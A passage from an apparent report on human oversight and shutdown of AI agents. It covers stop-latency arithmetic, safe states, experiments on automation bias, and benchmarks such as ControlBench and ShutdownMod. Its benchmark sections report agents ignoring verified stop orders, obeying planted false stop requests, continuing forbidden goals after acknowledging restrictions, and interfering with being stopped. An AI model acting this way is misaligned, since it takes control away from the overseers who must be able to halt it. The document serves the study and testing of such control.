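The analysis identified three dangerous cases involving a safety team's power to shut down a running copy of the agent: the team fails to use it on an agent that is producing harmful output, uses it on one that is working normally, or uses it too late. A shutdown can come too late even when all the equipment works, because the warning may sit in a queue or the team may see the problem but have to wait for an approval that company procedure requires. Testing each component separately would not reveal either delay.

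A second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. For example, staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same time. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once, all for the same reasons, such as pressure to work faster and growing trust in the agent. A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight, because the monitors are still set for the old model.

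### Whether a stop comes in time

One rule that Carlucci and colleagues derived is that the time people and their monitoring tools need to detect a problem and intervene must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity" for any action that matters to safety. A length of time can't be compared with a speed, so the sensible reading is that people must be able to notice a problem and act on it before the agent's next consequential action takes effect.

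The number of actions that an agent completes before a stop is its rate of action multiplied by the total delay:

actions before the stop = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent performs 2 actions a second. A monitor takes 30 seconds to detect a problem, a person takes another 60 seconds to decide to stop the agent, and the stop takes effect 5 seconds later. The agent completes 190 actions in those 95 seconds. If the operator had slowed it to one action every 10 seconds, it would have completed 9 or 10, depending on when in the cycle the problem began.

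Other changes help less in this example. If an automatic rule replaced the person's 60-second decision, the delay would fall to 35 seconds, in which the fast agent would still complete 70 actions and the slow agent 3 or 4. Even an instant switch would prevent only 10 of the fast agent's 190 actions.

These figures are illustrative, and real delays can be much longer. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If a session lasts an hour and the fault occurs at the start, 90 minutes pass before anyone looks. An agent that performs 2 actions a second could complete 7,200 actions in that hour, and other systems would have another 30 minutes to use the results. Such a review can support repair, but it cannot prevent anything that happens during the session.

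Carlucci and colleagues would require the system to detect when oversight is too slow, then either slow the agent or hold its outputs in a buffer until oversight catches up. A buffer lets the agent work at full speed, but it fills quickly. If the agent produces 7,200 outputs an hour and a reviewer clears 360, or one every ten seconds, the backlog grows by 6,840 an hour. A buffer therefore suits short bursts of work, or outputs that people can check in batches. For steady work, the agent has to slow to the reviewer's pace, or somebody has to decide which outputs can go through unchecked.

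The number of actions is also a crude measure of harm. Most of the 190 might be searches that change nothing, while one of the 9 or 10 might delete the only copy of a database. Slowing the system spreads out its actions but doesn't prevent the first one. If a single action can cause serious and irreversible harm, engineers have to block it or require approval first.

### Safe states and the price of false stops

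ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. They distinguish safety from correct operation. If a lender's AI system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan, it has failed to operate as specified, but in ISO/IEC's view it is not necessarily in an unsafe state. The applicant might consider losing the loan an unwanted consequence, so a designer has to decide whose unwanted consequences count before deciding which states are safe.

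Switching a system off does not always make it safe. Perez compares four kinds of stop. An escalator's is simple, since anyone may press the button and it is generally safe to do so, although a sudden halt can injure riders. A process plant must be shut down in sequence, because cutting the cooling before a reaction has ended could make things worse. On a railway network, a halted train affects those behind it. An AI agent may combine these problems, and its activity is spread over systems with different owners. Perez points out that legal requirements to stop a system in a safe state rarely define that state.

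Operators need both an orderly stop and an immediate one, with guidance on when to use each. An agent might move customer records by deleting each old entry and then writing a new one. An immediate stop between the two steps loses a record. If the agent holds a lock, which prevents other programs from changing the same data, an abrupt shutdown can also leave the lock in place. An orderly stop is safer because it lets the agent finish or reverse the current step, release its locks and start nothing new. But it takes time and relies on a process that may be faulty. If the agent is sending confidential files to a stranger, stopping it at once matters more than losing one record.

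False stops are also a problem, even when they damage no data. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 need stopping. Its monitor catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, which is about 100. About 11 of every 12 stops are then false, even though the monitor is accurate by most standards.

These stops can still be worthwhile. If each false stop costs the company 1 unit and each missed failure costs 99, the monitor prevents 891 units of losses at a cost of about 100. With these costs, stopping a session is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 1%. The calculation changes if people react to the false alarms. Carlucci and colleagues describe how false stops can erode trust, making staff less likely to order or obey the next one, and how repeated harmless warnings can lead people to ignore a real one. Using the lower rungs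 of the ladder when evidence is weak limits the harm from false stops, because an unnecessary ten-second pause annoys people less than losing an afternoon's work.

### Testing the design

A well-designed countermeasure may still fail after installation. ISO/IEC consider control effective only if someone applies it while the system can still be controlled with acceptable side effects, uses the right control points, and gets the intended result. They provide for verifying and validating these conditions, including by testing what the controls do and qualities such as their performance. They also include retrospective validation, which checks a system already in use against its records.

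IMDA recommends testing an agent's restrictions because a rule that isolates it from a network may go unenforced due to an underlying setting. In these negative tests, staff give the agent realistic tasks involving files or applications that it should not be able to reach, and confirm that it cannot reach them. Staff should also test whether they can stop the agent. They could start an agent with several sub-agents and a scheduled job, order a shutdown in the middle of a task, and then look for anything still running.

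Design analysis is better at showing that a system is inadequate than at showing that it will work. If an agent can disable its own kill switch, or can do irreversible damage in ten seconds when people need 95 seconds to respond, engineers can tell without an experiment that the design is inadequate. But a design with a separate control plane, complete records and a short planned delay can still fail because the person on duty misses the alarm.

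Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from documents describing how companies intend to operate, and did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice. They did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because the necessary data are not public. Other analysts might have modelled the system differently and found other hazards. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

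They recommend that companies check whether the safeguards hold in use by tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of accumulated exceptions to the agent's permissions. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so they suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. The time from alert to intervention is the most useful figure for judging a stop, because it replaces the assumed 95 seconds with a measured delay.

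## Experiments on people who oversee AI

A stop button is useful only if the person overseeing the system notices the failure. Psychologists and computer scientists study this problem by giving people an automated system that sometimes errs and comparing their decisions with the right answers. The results are mostly discouraging. People accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones, though how often depends a good deal on the task and the design of the job.

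### What an overseer needs

The EDPS adopted its four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk reliably.

*Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A worker beside a factory robot might need a stop button. Someone who oversees an AI tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a broken stop button or actions that the workplace ignores by default.

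*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks are imminent and which action would avert them. *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. An overseer can fail this condition through no fault of their own, for example if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk.

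Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment that fits this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. Taking away an overseer's power may therefore also weaken their sense that they understand the situation. But these findings concern what people felt, and an overseer who feels responsible may still miss an error.

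According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer's knowledge can be imperfect as long as it lets them achieve the purpose of the oversight. This standard is reasonable, but it means that a training certificate cannot establish whether somebody meets it. An employer has to test the overseer on outputs with known errors and check whether they notice the errors.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person identifies bad behaviour and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

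Many experiments measure synergy because researchers need only compare three accuracy figures. Controllability is a weaker requirement than synergy, since an overseer who makes a system slightly less accurate in ordinary cases may still be worth having if they stop it in the one case where it would kill someone.

### Overseeing as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a bad output. An overseer gathers cues, such as an odd result or a broken rule, until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in.

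The theory separates sensitivity from the criterion, which a simple accuracy score mixes together. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell bad outputs from good ones. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person demands before intervening. Two overseers with equal sensitivity may intervene at very different rates because one demands more evidence than the other.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that an overseer catches 80% of the errors but also stops 10% of the good outputs. The overseer catches 16 errors, misses 4 and stops 98 good outputs, so 16 of the 114 interventions are right, or about one in seven. Most of the interventions are wrong even though the overseer is fairly good at the job, because there are 49 good outputs for every bad one.

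In the standard version of the theory, the strength of evidence follows one normal distribution for good outputs and another, with the same spread, for bad ones. The overseer in the example then has a d′ of about 2.1. The table keeps that sensitivity fixed and changes only the criterion:

| Share of good outputs stopped | Errors caught (of 20) | Good outputs stopped (of 980) | Wrong decisions in total |
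|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 | 294 | 295 |
| 10% | 16 | 98 | 102 |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.2% | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The overseer in the last row makes the fewest wrong decisions but misses 16 of the 20 errors. An employer who rewards staff for overall accuracy, or who complains about every unnecessary stop, encourages them to work like that overseer. On this model, stopping 10% of good outputs makes sense if a missed error does about 30 times as much harm as a false stop. An employer therefore has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is before it can judge whether an overseer is doing well.

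The design of the AI system can also shift the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared recommendation-driven AI, which proposes an answer, with hypothesis-driven AI, which helps people weigh the evidence for possible answers. People performed equally well overall with either design, but they made different kinds of error because the designs affected how they assessed evidence, including when they were domain experts. An auditor who recorded only accuracy would see no difference between the two designs, even if one led to more missed errors and the other to more false stops.

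Automation bias takes two forms in this research. In an omission error, a person fails to notice that the automated system has gone wrong. In a commission error, they follow the system without considering information that contradicts it. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, but a warning about it doesn't tell them which outputs are wrong. If the warning only makes them more willing to reject outputs, they will catch more errors but also stop more good outputs.

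### Risk scores and automated advice

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use risk scores like those American courts consult before trial. They trained a model on records of released defendants to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The model was about as accurate as the tools then in use. The 554 people recruited online who passed checks on attention and understanding each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk for each. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score.

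The researchers paid a bonus that rose with

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicted a risk of 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not. Under this rule, people earn most on average by reporting what they really believe.

People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. Human review also introduced a racial bias. When the defendant was black, the score influenced people 25.9% more strongly to raise their risk estimate, and they were 36.4% more likely to deviate from the score towards a higher risk. The model did not use race as an input, but the profiles shown to participants included it because a judge would know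 it.

The participants were laypeople who earned an average of $3.54, and judges may behave differently. Green and Chen mention evidence from Kentucky, which in 2011 required courts to consult a risk assessment in every pretrial decision. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back. So judges can resist a machine's advice, although these figures don't show whether they were right to. In the later paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen examined how such scores can change both how people make decisions and how accurate those decisions are.

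The largest summary of this research, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one decision task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

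People and AI working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This weakens the case for oversight as a safeguard, since organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff. But most of these experiments predate the spread of large language models, and the average effect has not been stable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect in either direction.

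In 2025, Tobias Rieger and colleagues studied people who overrule a system that is right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on that work and lists similar findings from medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. It suggests that people overrule the system because they want to contribute, underestimate how good it is, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. The legal duty to oversee may strengthen the wish to contribute, because merely approving each output feels like not doing the job.

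An example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows why selective intervention is hard. A medical AI system is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. If each case has two possible answers and their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the doctor is right in only 8 of those. A doctor who always defers is right in 90 cases, one who always insists in 80, and one who tosses a coin over each disagreement in about 85. A doctor who overrode the AI in only those 8 cases would be right in 98, but this requires knowing when their own judgement is better.

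People also follow bad advice. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which human performance collapsed when the algorithm's prediction was badly wrong, even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. Signal detection theory reconciles this finding with Rieger's, because a person with low sensitivity, meaning little ability to tell good advice from bad, will overrule some good advice and follow some bad advice. Telling them to trust the system more or less only exchanges one mistake for the other.

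### Checking a language model that knows more

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could correct a language model on questions they mostly could not answer themselves. Each of 192 participants received four questions with two possible answers, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They gave a first answer, questioned the model and answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. The instructions suggested ways to expose weak answers, such as asking for specific facts first or testing each option separately.

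Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. They would have done better by copying its answers.

Of the participants' 768 answers, 192 were to questions that the model had got wrong. Participants got 72 of these right, correcting 38% of the model's errors. Their overall score of 71% means that they also failed to give the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases (18%) where the model had been right. This rough calculation from the published figures gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 2.1 for the overseer in the worked example.

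The 38% figure overstates how well participants caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Skilled questioning does work, but it corrected only about a fifth of the model's errors.

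Half the participants first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. They moved less readily towards the model's answer and did better when that answer was wrong. Overall they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also received research guidance from the model. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. It is worrying that looking things up, as a careful overseer would, can strengthen a false belief.

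In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the participants probably knew things the model did not. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the success could have come from participants simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy becomes less effective as models come to know nearly everything their overseers know.

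OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes are probably harder for a non-expert to recognise, which would make the overseer's task more difficult.

### How automation erodes the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch a process that rarely fails and take over when it does.

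People who supervise an automated process do badly at both monitoring it and taking over from it. They cannot pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practice, which they no longer get because the machine does the work. An operator who has watched a process for years without running it may be little better than a beginner, yet taking over calls for more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of supervisors can mislead an employer, because they cope well only after learning the job by hand, which their successors will never have done.

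She concluded that the most successful automation, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators. Her remedies included simulator practice and letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift. Few employers would welcome manual operation, since it gives up some of the efficiency they bought the machine for.

Gaube and colleagues regard her problem as unsolved and possibly worse with AI, since people who rely on it practise less and get less feedback on their own judgement. They cite a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload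 might explain part of the fall, but it suggests that skills may fade within months, even among specialists who still do the work every day.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents and drew on such findings to argue that the policies assign people a task that the evidence suggests they cannot perform. He also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. A government can adopt a controversial algorithm, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all.

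In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved. They may assume that someone will catch mistakes, explain a decision or listen to an appeal. Even a symbolic human role can make the process feel more familiar. An organisation can therefore gain the public's trust by appointing an overseer, even if the overseer prevents no harm.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it before relying on them to do so. This demand is sound but expensive to meet. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the dilemma for regulators: checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments take a lot of resources and would have to cover many different settings.

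Defenders of oversight reply that most experiments test badly designed jobs, and that better training, interfaces, workloads and teams can raise performance. They can also point to cases where people caught errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied call screeners at a child-welfare service whose software had shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about each family, which participants in a laboratory usually lack.

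The evidence for better interfaces is promising but mixed. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The machine acts alone if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. Restricting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate in some tasks. Showing people the system's confidence has had inconsistent effects, and Gaube and colleagues find that explaining the system's reasoning does not guarantee that people understand it or intervene reliably.

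A firmer approach is to use a rule to settle disagreements between the person and the AI. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025), 100 participants in a simulation judged delays in the controls of a remotely operated robot. Accuracy rose when the final answer was the more confident of the two judgements, the person's or the AI's. The size of the gain depended on how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and pairing people with a poorly calibrated AI made performance worse.

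*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that independent aggregation, in which people and AI judge separately before someone combines their answers, also improves accuracy. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups with several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and machines make different errors. Adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians improved the group's diagnoses. The study used only written cases.

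These results contradict the claim that human judgement adds nothing. They are weaker support for oversight, because the gains come from pooling judgements and not from a person's power to intervene. A rule that follows the more confident party will let an overconfident machine outvote a person who is right to object. The off-switch game has the same weakness, because an overconfident machine stops deferring to the person. An organisation could pool judgements for ordinary decisions while keeping a stop command that no vote can overturn.

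Workload may be the simplest thing to improve. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clear role, insight into how the system decided, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues drew twelve design considerations from these preferences but did not test whether applying them helps overseers catch more errors.

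Training has the weakest evidence behind it, although official texts rely on it most. Sterz and colleagues report that its benefits have been inconsistent, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected it. Overall, the reply refutes the view that oversight must fail, but it does not meet Green's demand, because an improvement in one task gives an agency little reason to rely on overseers in another until it has tested them there.

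### Why rare failures are hard to study

Experiments on oversight need errors for people to catch, so researchers include many. In the main study by Recchia and colleagues, one answer in four was wrong. If a real system made a serious error once in 10,000 outputs, an experiment the size of Green and Chen's, which had 13,850 predictions, would contain only one or two. Researchers would need about 60 such errors to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often overseers catch them, and that would take more than 600,000 outputs.

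Raising the error rate makes the experiment practical but changes the behaviour being studied. People who expect frequent errors look for them. Someone who has seen 9,000 good outputs in a row reasonably expects another and, according to the theory, will demand more evidence before intervening. Laboratory catch rates therefore probably overstate how often people catch rare failures, other things being equal.

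Conditions in these experiments usually differ from those of real oversight. Participants in the baggage-screening experiments of Rieger and Manzey (2020) had as little as 4.5 seconds per X-ray image, whereas an engineer deciding whether to halt a power plant's control system might have several minutes and colleagues to consult. Participants typically work for an hour or less, which is too short for the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. They also risk nothing by intervening. An employee who halts a profitable service must explain the decision to a manager, and may hesitate for that reason even when the evidence is clear. High stakes could also make people more careful, and experiments that pay volunteers small sums cannot show which effect is stronger.

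Some employers get closer to real conditions by planting known errors in live work. Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener reports it. The same method could measure how often people catch an AI system's mistakes when those mistakes are as rare as they are on the job, provided that someone removes each planted error before it causes harm. The method is harder to apply to shutdowns, because nobody will fake a disaster on a working system to test whether staff shut it down. Employers have to use drills and simulators instead, and staff usually know that the emergency is not real.

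## Tests of whether AI agents obey stop and override signals

An overseer who notices a failure still has to stop the agent, most obviously by telling it to stop. That usually requires the model's cooperation, because in 13 of the 17 frameworks surveyed in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, the model's output normally determines whether the agent's loop continues. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether agents obey when someone orders them to stop, changes their task or restricts what they may do. These tests measure obedience, but a working mechanism outside the agent can stop it even if it disobeys.

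### ControlBench

Li and colleagues built the ControlBench benchmark to test their claim that alignment does not guarantee control. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories. The categories are gaining a lasting foothold in a system, tampering with software that others rely on, running unauthorised commands, extracting confidential instructions, evading rules and monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems. Each task has a goal for the agent, a safety or control condition, a behaviour that the condition forbids, and a criterion for judging failure. Language models generated candidate tasks, often with wording that makes a harmful request look legitimate, and people then revised and selected them.

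The agent was OpenClaw, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It worked in an isolated container with files, a command line, web access and fake credentials. It failed a task if it materially advanced the forbidden behaviour despite the condition. It still failed if it refused only after taking dangerous steps.

Li and colleagues compared three settings. The first had no safeguards beyond the model's own training. The second, SafeSkills, added ready-made safety skills from a public directory. The third, AutoSkills, selected relevant safety instructions for each task and wrote new ones after sessions that went badly. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures, because Li and colleagues give exact rates for only some categories.

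| Share of tasks failed | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering internal information | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gaining a lasting foothold | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Extracting confidential instructions | 0.60–0.63 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Average of the other three categories | about 0.50 | about 0.42 | about 0.43 |

Neither addition helped much, and chance could explain part of the small differences. The set-up could also explain part of them, because the agent without safeguards had more opportunity to do harm. It had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the others had 10 minutes and five retries. Li and colleagues also observed that agents often acknowledged a restriction and then kept working towards the same goal, as if the restriction were a preference rather than an order.

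### Five properties of a controllable system

Because they hold that alignment alone is not enough, Li and colleagues want future systems to have five properties:

- *Authority*: control signals rank above the user's goals and the agent's plans.
- *Interruptibility*: a stop order halts the agent in time, including work it has delegated and other routes to the same goal.
- *Runtime enforceability*: the system can block an action or end a run, whatever training has encouraged the model to do.
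- *Persistence*: a restriction stays in force throughout a long task, and later messages cannot displace it.
- *Auditability*: a log lets people check afterwards which control decisions were made and why.

Li and colleagues address the objection that these failures only show incomplete alignment, which better training will fix. They argue that improving a system's default behaviour does not remove the need for human authority, which matters most when that behaviour turns out to be unsafe. The argument is sound, but ControlBench gives it little support, because a better-aligned model would have refused more of the tasks and scored better.

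Critics might also say that filters and monitors already provide control. Li and colleagues answer that an agent can often get around them. They partly accept another objection, that control makes systems more complicated and sometimes interrupts useful work. They think these drawbacks are acceptable where a loss of control would be worse, though low-risk uses may need less control. They also concede that somebody has to decide who may use the override.

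### What a ControlBench failure means

ControlBench tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, but not whether they obey orders to stop, because nobody gives such an order during the test. An agent that refused every harmful request would score very well even if it ignored every order to stop a legitimate task, while one that attempted every harmful request would score very badly even if it always stopped when told to.

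This happens because the control condition is part of the task description, and in some tasks it is only implicit. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the record of each session, labelled it harmful or not, and gave a risk score and a reason. It did not separately note whether the agent had received a stop signal and obeyed it. The failure rate therefore combines failures to refuse a harmful task with failures to obey a stop signal, and readers cannot calculate from it how often a plain stop order would fail.

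None of the three settings included an enforced stop either, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that none implements the control layer they propose. The safeguards relied mainly on instructions to the model. ControlBench is good evidence that more instructions do little to restrain an agent already pursuing a harmful task, but it doesn't show whether an operator could have ended the agent's process.

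### Direct tests of a stop order

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested the stop order by itself. They cut off records of agents doing ordinary programming work partway through, inserted a request to shut down and observed how a model responded. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the task had nearly used up its budget. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

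Across 63,000 trials, seven recent models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. These rates are far below the 63% on ControlBench, which fits the view that ControlBench mostly measures something other than noncompliance.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without the signature, and separately planted false stop requests in data that the agents read. The table shows the results for command-line tasks:

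| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Without a signature, Gemini obeyed almost every genuine order but also most of the false ones, while Qwen obeyed no false orders but ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so an operator needs a way to prove who is giving the order. Results improved with a signature, but the signature may not be the only cause, because the instructions that introduced it also identified the model's operator and specified how to reply.

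Proof of authority did not always make the models obey. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models cited unfinished work as their reason for not obeying, and Kimi K3 treated a budget warning as a reason to finish quickly.

The trials recorded only how the model responded to the order, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that prevented people from ever giving the order would count as fully obedient. Some models have interfered with being stopped in other researchers' tests, and the theory of shutdown gives some reason to expect this. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. AI judges rated the benchmark records as very likely to be tests, but they scored the developer sessions about the same as real use, and the failure rate in those sessions was still low.

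*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared voluntary stopping with an enforced stop on the same task. A halt notice appeared in a tool's output while the agent was working. Six models, several of them now old, stopped voluntarily in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. Munirathinam then added a small program outside the model that ended the loop as soon as the notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice and none of the 60 runs without one.

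The program could hardly fail once the notice arrived, so its perfect score is evidence that the software worked but adds nothing to what we know about the models. The same models could be stopped in 23% of runs or in all of them, depending on the software around them, which shows how much a model's obedience can differ from whether it can be stopped. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini acknowledged every halt order sent in the conversation itself but still finished the task in all 20 runs.

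An enforced stop still has to trigger in the right cases. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), automatic enforcement made attacks on agents 4.5 times less likely to succeed and wrongly halted fewer than 2% of harmless tasks. In all four false stops, the agent's plan contained cautious wording, such as a step to check the user's permission.

Sometimes an agent should stop without an order, for example when a step that later work depends on has failed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested this on 97 analytical tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped in only 23% of the cases where it should have. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as completing the task, the figure rose to 79%, but the share of cases in which it rightly carried on fell from 82% to 67%. Even with this instruction, 12 of the 13 agents tested stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should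 have, so pressure to finish explains only part of the failure to stop.

Redirecting an agent is harder to test, because the agent must accept the new instruction and be able to carry it out. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through tasks on websites. When the user corrected a mistaken request, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed just over half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Agents that never received the correction almost always failed, so the correction did affect behavior. The remaining failures may reflect a lack of skill more than disobedience.

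### Which instruction comes first

A stop order that relies on the model to comply works only if the model puts it ahead of the task. Developers train models to resolve such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, system messages rank highest, followed in order by messages from the application's developer, the user and outside tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with higher-ranked ones.

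An early test, *IHEval* (Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that the best open-weight model correctly resolved only 48% of conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, and their overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's request over text from a tool in 69.6%.

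The rule in *IH-Benchmark* closest to a stop order bans all tool use. Models obeyed it only 53.2% of the time on average, although GPT-5.4 always did. Telling models to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of cases. GPT-5.2, the model used in ControlBench, scored about 90% overall on IH-Benchmark, so respecting the hierarchy in ordinary conflicts evidently does not ensure that a model will refuse harmful tasks.

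Training can improve these scores. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between instructions that a program could grade, while another model kept searching for messages that would make it fail. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks to its replies rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model did slightly worse on measures of ordinary conversation.

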